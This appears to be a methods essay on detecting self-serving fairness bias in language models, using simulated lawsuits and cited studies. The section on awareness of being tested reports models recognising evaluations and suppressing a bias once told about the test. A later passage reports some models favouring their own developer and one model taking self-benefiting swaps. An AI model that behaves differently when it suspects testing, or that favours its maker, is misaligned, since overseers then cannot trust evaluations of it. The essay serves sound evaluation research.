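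The simplest check for recall is to ask the model, in a fresh context and without the case file, what the judge awarded. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used a similar test on 180 published papers. Claude Opus 4.7 reported remembering 14 of them, but none of the effect sizes it gave was close to the published one. A model's report that it remembers a study is therefore poor evidence that it can recall the numbers. A wrong answer doesn't rule out recall, because 27 pages of testimony may trigger a memory that a one-line question does not. The individual fairness estimates can also help, since few readers would arrive at exactly $30,560 by weighing the evidence, and a cluster of estimates at that figure suggests recall.

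A stronger check is to multiply every sum in the file, for example by 1.7, so that the motorcyclist sues for $170,000. A model that works from the file should then give estimates about 1.7 times as high, while one that has memorized the award may stay near $30,560. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced the citations in legal texts with invented ones. The answers stayed the same in 88 percent of cases, which suggests that the model was not relying much on memorization.

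Changing the amounts in a dispute leaves its story familiar, so the best test is a newly written dispute. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) used new stories in an experiment on rule-breaking, none of which were online before the models' training ended. New material can make a large difference. When Bose named the conformity experiment and told models to value group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of trials with the original lines but 3.8 percent with invented symbols. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 percent. So a new case does not always stop a model from acting out a bias if the prompt still names the experiment.

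### Awareness of being tested

A model may recognise a test even when the case is new. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which was which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

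An obvious test can miss a bias if models hide it when they notice they are being tested. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other prompts reversed the two causes. Like a role swap, this changes which answer the model has reason to favour but not the facts. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every estimate falls on the good side, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

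Betley and colleagues then added one sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell in almost every model they retested. It almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The added sentence may have acted as a warning to behave well, so although the result shows that models can suppress a bias when told about a test, it doesn't show that they do so whenever they suspect one.

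The evidence is less alarming when models suspect a test without being prompted to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, but it studied just one model's behaviour in depth.

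A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning text for remarks about tests is not a sufficient check. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks in fewer than 5 percent of their answers under every condition. Summaries also omit some of these remarks. Betley and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts and 2.6 percent of the summaries.

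If the side shift is already zero, telling the model about the test can't reduce it further, so the experimenter should instead make the prompt look more like ordinary work. The neutral clerk who controls for user-siding may look like part of an experiment. The same question could come in a law firm's routine request for a case valuation, with docket numbers and dated letters. If the side shift is zero with the clerk and $8,000 with the routine request, the clerk's wording may have hidden a bias. The added documents must be identical for both sides.

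### What the word "fair" brings with it

A model may associate "fair" with an equal split and call $50,000 fair in any $100,000 lawsuit. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a study of models dividing money, also set the expected behaviour of a "fair" player at 50 percent in either role. To detect this default, the experimenter can change the claim to $137,000 without changing the injuries or the evidence. A model that moves from $50,000 to $68,500 is probably halving the claim. Other models may favour a round number such as $30,000, which would produce a cluster of identical answers.

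*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how the question affects a model's fairness judgments. Each model stood in for 150 people from an earlier experiment and answered the same ten questions as each person, for about 1,500 answers per model. In every question, the model was one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure and had already received a share.

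The experimenters varied the prompts in three ways. Some prompts asked whether the share was acceptable, while others asked whether the model wanted to swap with another pirate. The experimenters counted a refusal to swap as judging the share fair. Some prompts showed only the model's own share, while others showed all four. Some also revealed how much the other pirates valued their own shares and the model's. The table gives the percentage of shares judged fair.

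| | Asked if acceptable | Asked about swapping | Own share shown | All shares shown | Others' values hidden | Others' values shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 31 | 80 | 86 | 58 | 47 |
| Phi-4-14B | 63 | 26 | 36 | 69 | 50 | 39 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42 | 28 | 4 | 43 | 38 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 27 | 33 | 45 | 40 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 36 | 77 | 73 | 55 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 46 | 33 | 14 | 27 | 44 |
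| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 26 | 34 | 19 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30 | 26 | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

When asked about a swap, people and most models were less likely to count as judging their share fair, but DeepSeek-R1 was much more likely to. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra. Showing all the shares made Phi-4 much more accepting and GPT-5.6-Terra less accepting. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered acceptance rates across models, though less in the advanced reasoning models.

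The swap question partly measures self-interest, because a pirate can think its share is fair and still want a better one. GPT-5.6-Terra made 99 percent of the available swaps that would benefit only itself, while people made 72 percent. Asking an agent what it wants may therefore reveal self-interest that asking what is fair would not.

Han and colleagues also used another model to label the rule behind each answer, based on three models' reasoning texts. When these models were shown only their own share, they checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of division. A model that applies the same arithmetic rule in every role will show no side shift. The pirates' exact values make such a rule easy to apply, whereas a lawsuit has no agreed value for each piece of testimony. The experiment doesn't show whether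 models would shift in a lawsuit, because it included no comparison of opposing roles on the same division and no outsider's view.

### Cases that are too clear

A dispute with nothing to interpret, such as the admitted debt of $10,000, can't reveal a biased reading of evidence, so a side shift of zero there doesn't show whether the agent is biased in ambiguous cases.

Before assigning any roles, the experimenter can ask several people or different models for a neutral estimate. The case is too clear to reveal bias if all the estimates fall between $9,500 and $10,500, but a range of $15,000 to $60,000 leaves room for it. Repeated runs of one model are a weaker check, because a model can give the same figure every time even when other readers' estimates vary widely.

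For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) chose moral dilemmas without an obvious answer and changed a detail in each, such as making a stranger in danger a family member. Across 22 models, these changes typically made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Many of the newer models had strong preferences even in these dilemmas, but models that strongly favoured following the rule shifted about as much as the others. A confident answer to a neutral prompt therefore doesn't prove that a case is too clear to reveal self-serving fairness.

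### Wording that invites balance

Instructions such as "consider both sides equally" can suppress the bias an experiment is meant to detect. Betley and colleagues saw this when they asked coding agents to choose the best of four answers to each of several questions. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. Both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex favoured answers attributed to more capable models. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a "fair, objective assessment" removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, while telling them which columns to load removed it in both.

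Those agents could avoid the bias by never opening the column of labels, but a negotiator can't avoid seeing its role, which is already in its context. Asking a negotiator to be fair may therefore be less effective.

The fairness question already asks for a neutral third party's view, and removing that phrase would change what the experiment measures. The experimenter can remove any other appeals to balance and run a second version that asks only for "a reasonable settlement". If the side shift is zero with the neutral wording and $8,000 without it, the model can disregard its assigned side when prompted to, but it may not do so while bargaining without such a prompt.

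### Coarse scales and missing answers

Coarse answer options can hide or exaggerate the difference between what a model calls fair as the plaintiff and as the defendant. Suppose it would call $35,000 fair as the plaintiff and $29,000 as the defendant, but must choose between $0, $25,000, $50,000, $75,000 and $100,000. It picks the nearest option, $25,000, both times, and the $6,000 difference disappears. Estimates of $39,000 and $36,000 would become $50,000 and $25,000, turning a $3,000 difference into $25,000. If the estimates vary enough between runs, some will cross to the next option and the average will recover part of the true difference. Asking for an exact dollar amount avoids the problem.

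Yes-or-no questions are even coarser. If changing a detail raises the probability of breaking a rule from 20 to 30 percent, the more likely answer remains "no." Sauter and Schirmer therefore measured the change in probability and also counted reversed decisions.

Refusals can hide a shift when a program discards them. In one of Bose's tests, which asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups, the model refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona and about 2 percent with either of two personas. Bose's program at first recorded these refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise curly apostrophes. If a plaintiff's agent tends to refuse in the runs where it would have named a high figure, its remaining answers will make it look more moderate than it is. The experimenter should count refusals separately for each side.

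### Shifts that cancel out

Positive and negative shifts can cancel in an average over models as well as over cases. The side shifts below are invented examples for two models and two disputes.

| | Road accident | Unpaid rent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $12,000 | −$2,000 | $5,000 |
| Model B | −$8,000 | −$2,000 | −$5,000 |
| Average | $2,000 | −$2,000 | $0 |

The four shifts average zero, although none of them is zero. Squaring them before averaging prevents positive and negative values from cancelling, and gives an average of 54 million. Sampling error contributes to this figure, so the experimenter has to subtract the square of the standard error, which is about 10 million with 20 runs per role. The square root of the remaining 44 million is about $6,600, an estimate of the typical size of the true shifts regardless of direction. If all four true shifts were zero, an average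 square as large as 54 million would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments.

Biases can point in different directions in different models. When users asked how likely the AI boom was to collapse and mentioned an investment in a particular company, Betley and colleagues found that Claude models favoured Anthropic, GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Effects can also cancel within one model when results are averaged across prompts. Bose measured how much more often gpt-oss-120B chose a safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains instead of losses. The difference was 62 percentage points without a persona, 56 with an agreeable one and −32 with a sceptical one, so the average of 29 matches none of the three results.

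### Positive controls and upper bounds

A null result is convincing only if the experiment could have detected a shift. To check this, the experimenter can add a positive control, a condition in which the answer should change. In the motorcycle case, the experimenter might tell each agent to name the figure most favourable to its client that it could defend to a judge. If the plaintiff's agent and the defendant's agent still give the same figure, the model may be ignoring its role, or the scale may be too coarse. The experimenter can also ask each agent which party it represents after it gives its estimate.

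A persona makes a poor positive control. Han and colleagues told models they were selfish and cared only about their own well-being, but this did not consistently raise or lower the models' fairness judgments. An instruction about the figure itself is more likely to work.

An openly partisan prompt might produce a $60,000 difference, but that wouldn't show that the experiment could detect a $5,000 difference. To test this, the experimenter can add an undisputed $5,000 medical bill only to the plaintiff's file. The two agents' estimates should then differ by roughly $5,000 even if neither is biased.

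Passing these controls doesn't rule out every hidden bias. A model that recalls $30,560 when asked what is fair may still name $80,000 when told to be partisan, and so may a model that suppresses its bias during tests, so the checks for recall and test awareness are still necessary.

A prompt can hide a bias by making the right choice too clear. This may have happened in Bose's experiment on the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. In nine of 12 conditions, mentioning the earlier spending had no effect on gpt-oss-120B, and in the other three the effect was below 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in humans. Bose reports this null result well, noting that a choice that never occurs in 160 answers could still have a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent. But the prompts said that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning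 it was more cost-effective, and the experiment had no positive control to test whether any bias could appear in such a clear case.

A report of side shifts should likewise give an upper limit instead of saying "no bias found." If the measured shift is $1,000 with a 95 percent margin of error of $6,200, the true shift for that case could plausibly be anywhere from −$5,200 to $7,200. That range rules out a shift as large as the $17,709 gap between people in the 1993 experiment, but not one of $5,000. With 200 runs per role instead of 20, the margin would fall to about $2,000 and, if the measured shift stayed the same, the upper limit would fall to about $3,000. Before the first run, the experimenter should decide the smallest shift that would matter, then collect enough answers to rule it out.
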